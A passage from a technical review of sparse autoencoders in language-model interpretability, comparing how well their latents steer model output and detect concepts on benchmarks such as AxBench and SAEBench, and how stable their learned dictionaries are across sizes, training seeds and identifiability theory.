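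Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team in a 2025 competition on MIB loosened the linear restriction by adding non-linear steps to DAS. This raised its best score on Llama-3.1-8B from 64 to 79 percent for the country and from 70 to 79 percent for the language. A version with a small extra network, active only during training, did no better on the RAVEL cities than one with a single simple non-linear function. That is mild evidence against memorisation, since the larger map had more room for it. Arad and colleagues nevertheless cite Sutter and colleagues and warn that the new methods may have learned the variables themselves rather than found them in the model. An obvious control would be to train the methods on a randomly initialised Llama, which contains no information about cities.

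## Steering a model's output

Unlearning and RAVEL test whether an edit changes a model's answers to particular questions. Steering instead shifts the activations so that a concept, such as baseball, appears in whatever the model writes.

The simplest way is to add the same direction to the activation vector at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction can be that of an SAE latent or a difference of means, which is the average activation vector over texts that contain the concept minus the average over texts that don't.

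The other common way is to clamp a latent at $\alpha$ on every token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a version that keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. In that case, clamping latent $i$, with direction $d_i$, works out as

$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Clamping also adds the latent's direction, but the amount depends on how active the latent already is. If $\alpha$ is 100, a token where the latent is inactive gets 100 units, and a token where it has an activation of 40 gets 60. Most latents are inactive on most tokens, so the two methods usually have much the same effect. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration of clamping, from 2024, clamping one latent made Claude 3 Sonnet keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

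A test of steering has to measure both how strongly the concept appears in the output and how good the writing is, because steering that is too weak has no effect and steering that is too strong ruins the text.

### Intervening to check a label

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue that intervention is both a basic goal of interpretability and a way to check explanations. If a latent is labeled "references to coffee", raising its activation should make the model write about coffee.

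They tried this with ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts and four language models. An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated the coherence of each text, and its ratings correlated well with human ratings.

SAE latents needed large edits to succeed. The best interpretability method was usually the logit lens, which takes a direction for each word from the model's output matrix. It had an advantage because success was defined as producing a particular word. But asking the model to discuss the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interpretability methods.

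Bhalla and colleagues attribute the SAEs' weakness to bad labels. A latent labelled "coffee" was sometimes about beans and coffee beans, so raising it only sometimes produced text about coffee. But label errors cannot explain all the failures in the study. The researchers also trained linear probes on texts whose labels they had checked, and these steered poorly too, despite being 100 percent accurate on held-out texts.

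Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction is the one the model uses. In this study, the edits made with SAEs were nearly perpendicular to those made with the logit lens, even when both made the model write about the same topic, such as yoga.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from labels that a language model had written for SAE latents after reading texts that activate each latent. For each concept they provided 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. They tested two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B.

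In the steering half, the model answers ten ordinary instructions for each concept. Five of them serve to choose the strength and the other five to score the result. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it addresses the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

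Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give an example of each score from their own AxBench runs. With a latent for alcohol clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and added a warning about excessive drinking. This response scored 1.5. With a latent for China clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This response scored zero because it ignored the instruction.

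In the detection half, each method must distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. Performance is measured by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* keeps most of these figures up to date.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not listed | 0.615 |
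| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting puts an instruction to include the concept, written by another language model, before the user's request. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

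The SAE's steering score may be no better than an unsteered model's. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a score of 0.169 for an unsteered Gemma model on 50 AxBench concepts. The score is presumably above zero because some concepts appear in ordinary answers. The comparison is rough because the two protocols differ.

Newer methods have scored higher than prompting. HyperSteer, which trains a network to produce steering directions, scored 0.742 and 1.091 on layer 20 of the two models, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) also reports beating prompting on both models, using edits trained to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. Neither method uses SAE latents.

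### Why better detection did not help

The ordinary SAE method uses the latent whose label supplied the concept. The variant in the table uses the labelled examples to find the latent that best detects the concept. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary contained good detectors that selection by label had missed. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the detection test seems to require little more than recognising typical vocabulary. Choosing latents by detection slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

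The linear probe shows an even larger gap, with nearly the best detection score and the worst steering score. Jørgensen and Hansen cite brain-imaging work that helps explain this. Suppose a concept adds 1 to one neuron, while unrelated background activity adds the same varying amount to that neuron and a second one. The best detector subtracts the second neuron from the first to cancel the background, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept only moves activations along (1, 0), so steering along the detector's direction also lowers the second neuron's activation, which the concept doesn't affect.

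SAEs partly avoid this problem, because they detect with the encoder and steer with a separate direction from the decoder. But a latent may promote something different from what activates it, and choosing latents by when they fire cannot reveal this. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent describe what activates a latent and, separately, what the model becomes more likely to write when the latent is amplified. Both descriptions passed the researchers' checks for 215 latents in Gemma-2-2B, and for 70.7 percent of those latents the two descriptions had different meanings. One latent fires on words about currency and promotes words such as "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". Another fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

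Ranking latents by activation doesn't work much better when researchers steer with many latents at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ranking methods and found that using more of the top-ranked latents did not consistently improve steering.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose selecting latents by what they do to the model's output. They first use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours. The latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. To get its output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplify the latent, and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. With a neutral prompt, the score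 is approximately

$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is that token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Any token with a real chance of coming next ranks near the top, so the score is close to $p$.

One latent in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Amplifying a latent with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Across both Gemma models, latents in early layers tended to have high input scores and latents in late layers tended to have high output scores, but few latents had both.

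Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B and left out latents with low output scores.

| Result on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues' run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, their run with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Their own run without the filter scored higher than the published one, so the filter accounts for only part of the nearly threefold improvement they describe over the published scores. Adding the filter to that run multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the total gain did not come from the filter.

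Arad and colleagues suggest that their sample of instructions may have differed from AxBench's, or that scores from a language-model judge may be unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order of averaging may matter too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over the answers, whereas Arad and colleagues describe averaging each rating over a concept's test answers first. Averaging first can never give a lower score, and it can give a higher one. Suppose two answers are both rated 2 for fluency, but one is rated 2 for the concept and 0 for following the instruction, and the other is rated 0 and 2. In AxBench both answers score zero. If the ratings are averaged first, they become 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and their harmonic mean is 1.2.

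The filter also changes which concepts count. When a concept's own latent has a low output score, the filter drops both the concept and the latent instead of looking for a better latent, while the published methods had to handle all 500 concepts. Dropping concepts can make a method look better than it is. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, raising the minimum score for fluency and instruction-following from 1.4 to 1.5 increased one method's apparent gain over no steering from 96 to 119 percent, only because the stricter minimum excluded concepts that the method handled badly.

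Liu and colleagues tested the output-score filter under stricter conditions. They used AxBench's own code and judge on Gemma-2-2B and compared filters on identical texts, with each filter keeping the same share of concepts. The output-score filter did about 6 percent worse than no filter, and a filter based on their agent's descriptions did 23 percent better than no filter. This shows that the benefit of the output score depends on the model and the protocol. It doesn't refute the result on the larger model, and Liu and colleagues don't claim it does.

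### Relabelling the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen left the dictionary alone and gave its latents new labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as law, cooking and sports, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They treated each latent as a detector that predicts a tag when the latent fires on a large enough share of a post's tokens. They then scored every pairing of a latent and a tag with a calibrated F1:

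$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

TP, FP and FN count the correct detections, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The constant $\pi_0$ is set to 0.001, so the score behaves as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, and false alarms lower it sharply. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts have a tag, and a latent detects 800 of them with 18 false alarms. Its ordinary F1 is 0.88, but $w$ is 111, so its calibrated F1 is 0.42.

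They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best tag-latent pairs for each forum and layer. They clamped each latent in Gemma-2-9B and tested it with AxBench's judging method, using the paired tag as the concept. For several forums, the average score was close to the LoRA score published in AxBench but below the score for prompting.

The comparison with LoRA is weak because the two methods were tested on different concepts. The tags are simpler than AxBench's concepts, and the prompt baseline also scored higher on them. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, but Jørgensen and Hansen used its published score instead of training it on them. That score is also modest for fine-tuning. LoReFT, another fine-tuning method in AxBench, scored 0.777 and 0.764 on the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, where LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580. *On Potentiality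 and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a LoRA trained on the 500 concepts with Gemma-2-2B, although with different instructions and shorter answers.

Keeping the best 50 pairs also makes the task easier. In AxBench, the SAE must steer towards a given concept, even if the dictionary has no suitable latent. Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the concepts that best matched a latent in an SAE with about 131,000 latents. Their result therefore shows that some latents in the dictionary steer well, but it is little evidence of how well the dictionary would steer towards a concept that a user picks. The result may also depend on the model, since they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its public SAEs.

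Other parts of the experiment are more convincing. The researchers tested latents and prompts with the same tags and instructions, and the latents nearly matched the prompts on the rating for including the concept. Random latents with their original labels scored much lower. The researchers did not use four of the forums or one of the two layers to tune the method. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, so they had identified latents that produce a concept mostly by when those latents fire. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where better detectors did not steer better. One possible reason is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the clearest matches, while AxBench needed a latent for every concept.

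The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have underrated the SAE. When a latent for cavalry was clamped, the model rewrote "The chicken is ready to eat" to include a horse, but the judge gave it zero for the concept. The judge also gave zero to a Spanish-language comment produced with a latent for Spain. In a small trial, students rated some of the texts more generously than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

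### Separating the dictionary from its labels

An SAE's score on AxBench depends on the dictionary, the labels, the rule for choosing latents and how strongly the chosen latent is amplified. The label determines both which latent is chosen and what the judge looks for. For example, amplifying a latent that fires on currency but promotes country names may make the model write about Somalia, as the latent's direction would predict, and the output may still score zero for "currency". A wrong label harms LoRA and difference of means much less, because they learn from examples written to fit the label. Taking the concepts from SAE labels helps the SAE, however, because it guarantees at least one candidate latent for each concept.

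To separate these influences, Gerlach (2026) kept the dictionary and the concepts the same and changed only how latents were chosen. The method, SAELogits, uses example texts to find candidate latents and then has a language model check the words that each latent promotes. It scored 0.351 on all 500 concepts at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.140 for the SAE in AxBench (SAELogits, *Results*). It used the latent that had supplied the concept's label in only 31 cases. The dictionary could therefore be used to steer much better than AxBench had found, although still worse than ReFT-r1.

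Jørgensen and Hansen provide a second check by restoring the original labels of the latents they had selected. These latents still steered better than random latents with original labels, so their selection had found better latents, apart from any benefit of better labels. Selecting more interpretable latents may not be enough, since *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak link between interpretability and steering.

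The choice of steering strength can reverse the ranking of two methods. When Gerlach steered towards six emotions and tuned the strength for each, SAELogits scored 0.702 and a difference of means applied at every layer scored 0.688. With one strength for all six, SAELogits scored 0.624 and the difference of means scored 0.672.

A low score is weak evidence against a dictionary, because a better way of choosing latents might raise it. A high score shows that the dictionary is adequate for steering with that procedure, but the score may be mostly due to the procedure. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) combined 100 latents to make Gemma-2-9B ask a particular kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. This worked better than a written instruction for five of the seven kinds. The method ignores the latents' labels, so bad labels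 could not make it worse, but it chose and weighted the latents using at least 10,000 sample texts for each kind.

With enough latents, such a procedure could build almost any direction, including a difference of means, even if no single latent meant anything. An SAE can still offer a way to inspect the direction. Gerlach found that a difference of means built from positive Yelp reviews made the model mention food in unrelated texts, such as a letter to one's parents. SAELogits could leave out the latents about food and keep those about praise, although the evidence is a handful of examples. Researchers could test how much the dictionary contributes to the steering itself by running the same procedure on a dictionary of random directions, as Makelov and colleagues did when they edited names.

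## Whether tasks, sizes and training runs single out one dictionary

If SAEs can find a correct decomposition, two training runs should produce the same latents, and a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add new ones. One dictionary should perhaps also do well at every task, but this is less certain because even a correct dictionary could fail at a task that allows only a few latents.

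### Different tasks favour different SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues made the broadest comparison across tasks. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Their benchmark, SAEBench, has eight measures: loss recovered, sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, unlearning and automated interpretability. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

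The Matryoshka SAE came closest to winning. With 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 between 40 and 200, it led on five of the eight measures: sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. It led by 30 to 40 percent on absorption and SCR. But it reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0, so a researcher comparing designs by reconstruction alone would have rejected it.

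Its lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and on Pythia-160M it had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test. The original ReLU design led in single-latent probing at a high L0 but scored worse than the others on five measures.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and their latents were easier to describe. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. SCR also fell in most designs but generally rose in the Matryoshka SAE. The fall persisted when the researchers ablated numbers of latents other than twenty, so it does not seem to be explained by twenty latents being a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The researchers suspect that feature splitting caused it. The larger SAEs may also have needed more training data, since every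 SAE saw the same amount.

No single L0 was best on every metric either. A low L0 tended to make latents easier to interpret, while a high L0 improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400, well outside the range researchers normally use, and sparse probing and SCR scores were sometimes highest at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

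They did not combine the scores into one, partly because users' priorities differ. The measures also have different scales, and some are noisier than others. The choice of weights can change which SAE ranks higher. Suppose one SAE scores 0.9 on reconstruction and 0.5 on disentanglement, and another scores 0.7 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first ranks higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. If disentanglement counts three times as much as reconstruction, the second ranks higher, by 0.625 to 0.60.

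### Interpretability as a guide to steering

Perhaps some general quality, such as interpretability, makes an SAE good at most tasks. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this for steering with 90 SAEs, which covered five designs, six levels of L0 and three language models. Each SAE received SAEBench's automated interpretability score and an AxBench steering score. The study then took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better:

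$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The result was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50). At an L0 of about 520 it was −0.22, but that group had only 15 SAEs, so this could easily be chance.

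The study also tested a new way of selecting latents, which keeps those that, when amplified, most change the model's confidence in its most likely next words. This selection at least doubled the average steering score on each of the three models. An SAE's interpretability had no clear relation to how much its score improved (τ = −0.07), and the study concludes that interpretability matters even less for the latents that steer best. But this correlation uses the percentage improvement, not the final score. An interpretable SAE that already steered well had less room to improve, so interpretable SAEs may still have steered better than others after the selection.

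### What changes in a larger dictionary

Bricken and colleagues saw feature splitting in their first SAEs. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. If larger dictionaries only divided latents in this way, a small dictionary would be a coarser version of a large one.

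In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is all that happens. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature is made of smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and used two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

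Their first experiment, called stitching, tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding one latent to it from a larger SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so they use the latent to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. There are too many combinations to test, so they classify latents by direction. In GPT-2, a latent counts as new if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, a threshold that roughly separated helpful additions from harmful ones.

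In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 latents had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fires, the larger SAE's squared error was 0.29 higher than elsewhere, and the smaller SAE's was 0.59 higher. The smaller SAE therefore seems to miss something about that phrase altogether. Leask and colleagues could turn an SAE with 768 latents step by step into one with 12,288 by adding the new latents and swapping the others. Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average.

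Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that training had merged features. In a second experiment, Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's directions instead of on a network's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and was trained on the directions of an SAE with 49,152. It rebuilt each direction from about four parts on average. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, had parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

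To check these parts, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

Stitching gives strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the evidence that large ones are not atomic is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so much of "Einstein" may not reduce to the parts it found. A network could also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie close to those of other scientists, and a meta-SAE would still find a shared "scientist" part.

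Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and suggest that anyone looking for them try other methods.

### Why training splits features

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the best dictionary must meet when training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the L1 norm. One condition is that no latent fires only when some other latent is active. A dictionary with one latent for base64 and another for digits in base64 violates this condition.

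Feature splitting has the same cause as absorption. A single latent that combines the digit and base64 directions can reconstruct digits in base64 at a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents, so the general base64 latent stops firing on them. If letters and encoded text also get combined latents, the general latent has no inputs left to fire on, and the base64 feature has split into the narrower latents.

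Training would therefore split a general concept even if the network had it, so splitting is not evidence that the network lacks the concept. It also means that a larger SAE is not a closer approximation to the network's own features. Dorrell shows that as a dictionary grows, the best solution eventually gives each direction in the data its own latent, which is the lookup table that Gao and colleagues had warned about.

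The best dictionary may also depend on the text used for training. Dorrell found that real SAEs meet the conditions on their training data, but violate them more as the data becomes less similar to it.

### Different random seeds

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the matches were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

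SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Paulo and Belrose then trained more SAEs on Pythia-160M, nine in total, and about 35 percent of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. This fraction fell slowly as they added runs, and the trend suggested that it would not reach zero.

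Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The closest latent in the other SAE fired on short fragments inside longer words. So a single training run can miss interpretable features, although shared latents were easier to interpret on average.

Overlap between dictionaries trained with different seeds fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a universal list of the features a model uses. They learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so researchers cannot use that collection to measure how much its dictionaries depend on the seed.

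Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent's direction had a close match in the other runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of them. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used a different model and also required the encoder weights to match.

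Gerasimov and colleagues ablated four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less than half as often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable latents tended to respond to surface details, such as fragments of words or punctuation.

The unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in different runs, so they were not random. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. SAEs reliably recovered the other 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The plane has only two dimensions, so there are many similar ways to divide it among 20 latents. Two SAEs can therefore cover the same region with different latents, although the test does not prove that every unstable latent in a real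 model arises this way.

They also trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, and most of the stable latents disappeared. Their disappearance is good evidence that stable latents depend on something the trained network has learned, although it does not show that the network uses each of them as a unit. Automated interpretability would not have revealed the difference between the two networks, because many latents from the random one also received high scores.

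### What the theory guarantees

Mathematicians studied when data determine a dictionary long before SAEs existed. They call a dictionary identifiable if the data allow only one, apart from the order of its directions and their scale. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt one of these results to SAEs. It requires that two different codes, each with at most $k$ active latents, never produce the same vector:

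$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

Here $A$ is the dictionary, and $f$ and $f'$ are lists of activation values. The earlier dictionary with directions for French, for code and for the two together fails this test at $k = 2$, because it can produce (1, 1.73) in two ways.

Suppose that two dictionaries both pass the test and both rebuild the data perfectly with at most $k$ active latents. The theorem says that they must be the same dictionary, provided the data include a certain set of

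$$n = k \binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples, where $d$ is the number of latents. For 16 latents with 3 active, this is 940,800. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, it is about 10 to the power of 363, far more text than could ever exist. The requirement is sufficient but may not be necessary. Song and colleagues trained SAEs on only 50,000 synthetic examples in the smaller case, and the TopK dictionary matched the true one with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. A ReLU SAE reached 0.63.

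Real SAEs do not rebuild their data perfectly. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, about 11 percent of the variance was left over. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a result that allows for some error. Two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations if:

- both have low reconstruction error on almost all of the data
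- latents that fire on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, have nearly perpendicular directions
- latents occur in enough different combinations, and with enough different strengths.

They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same input, so a stable dictionary does not guarantee that the same latents activate.

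The condition on combinations requires that, for every latent, there are two inputs that share that latent and no other. If a latent for the word "short" always fires together with one for "starts with S", any two inputs that share the first also share the second. A dictionary that represents this hierarchy faithfully therefore breaks the condition, while one with absorption can satisfy it, because its latent for "short" fires alone. So even where the theorem applies, two SAEs could learn the same dictionary, one that distorts the network's features.

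Other results have their own restrictions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows for an unknown number of features, but it requires them to be nearly perpendicular and limits how many can occur together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE's best solution is unique when features are so rare that almost no input contains two of them, whereas a sentence in a real text usually has many properties at once.

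How well an SAE recovers the true dictionary from synthetic data depends on how many true directions there are and how common each one is. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 768-entry vectors built from known directions. With 3,072 true directions, all equally common, a TopK SAE's dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true one. With 12,288 directions, the similarity fell to 0.18. Recovery also got worse when some features were much more common than others, as they are in language. These differences may explain why some earlier studies on synthetic data reported success and others failure. Nobody knows which setting is closest to a real language model.

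### Making consistency a goal

A realist, who believes that a network has its own set of features, can reply that these features may exist even if the methods for finding them are unstable. Synthetic tests by Song and colleagues support this reply. In one test, an SAE had 160 latents for data with 80 true features. Dictionaries from different runs matched the true features well (0.95) but matched one another less well (0.77), because the spare latents let runs settle on different good matches for the same feature. When an SAE had only 80 latents for 800 features, both figures fell, to 0.75 and 0.60. These tests show that runs can disagree even when a correct decomposition exists, but they don't show that one exists for language models.

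Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct". This is too strong if the dictionaries are incomplete, since each may have found some of the true features. Such a difference is still a good reason not to treat one SAE as a full account of a network.

Song and colleagues want researchers to make consistency a standard test of SAEs. Otherwise, they argue, other researchers cannot replicate findings about particular latents, and people have to interpret every new dictionary from the beginning. To measure consistency, they pair the latents of two dictionaries and average the similarity of their directions:

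$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} |\cos(a_i, a'_j)|$$

$M$ is a one-to-one pairing of the $n$ latents in each dictionary, and the formula uses the pairing with the highest total. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. The rarest latents averaged 0.51 and the most common 0.96, so consistency is lowest for rare concepts, some of which may be very important. Pairs with similar directions also had similar descriptions, which suggests that the score reflects more than geometry.

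Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found. They tuned each design to be as consistent as possible, but their ReLU SAEs had many latents that almost never fired, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found ReLU more consistent. At about the same L0, 81 percent of their ReLU latents were stable, against 52 percent for TopK. But their ReLU SAE reconstructed activations less well, explaining 83 percent of the variance against 89 percent for the TopK SAE.

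Song and colleagues answer the pragmatic view by arguing that a useful decomposition is more useful if it is stable. This is convincing for anyone who wants to publish a claim about a particular latent, but someone who needs a single edit to work could keep the SAE that works.

Several methods from 2026 improve consistency. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder weights to its direction, which made dictionaries of 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B more alike across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often, and trained briefly starting from those. The resulting SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and remained competitive on SAEBench, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

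Choi and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues had done, because a single pass through a simple encoder often picks poor activation values even when the dictionary is good. Their method, ConSDL, repeats three steps:

1. For each vector, search for the activation values that best balance reconstruction error against the L1 penalty, with the dictionary held fixed.
2. Keep the latents this search selected, but recompute their values without the penalty, which had made them too small.
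3. Update the dictionary to reduce the error, and push apart very similar directions that are active on the same vector.

ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. On two language models and two image models, its dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 across seeds, which was 17.6 percent above the average of six SAE designs but only 1.9 percent above the best of them. The gains in the consistency of activation values were larger, at 35.9 percent over the average and 13.3 percent over the best. All four models are small, and the search makes training take more compute.

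Greater consistency has not improved task scores so far. ConSDL did about as well as ordinary SAEs at sparse probing. Nelson and colleagues compared a TopK SAE with three variants on Pythia-160M. AbsTopK allows negative activation values, iSAE also keeps the directions of latents that fire together more distinct, and iSAE-ME adds a multi-step encoder.

| Design | Similarity of dictionaries across seeds | Overlap in active latents across seeds | Sparse probing | SCR | TPP |
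|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

AbsTopK was the most stable design, but it had the lowest scores for sparse probing and TPP. The differences in probing are too small to matter. Nelson and colleagues suggest that SCR may favour TopK, because setting a latent to zero has a clearer meaning when the latent cannot be negative. A user who cares only about these tasks would have little reason to choose the more stable SAE.

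*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and present an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. Even if SAEs became more consistent across seeds, the second recommendation would still apply, because researchers would still have to choose a dictionary size. On an image model, ConSDL with 3,072 latents learned a single latent for golden retrievers. With 12,288 latents and a higher L0, it learned six related latents, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same retriever latent at both sizes.

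## Whether good scores show a good dictionary

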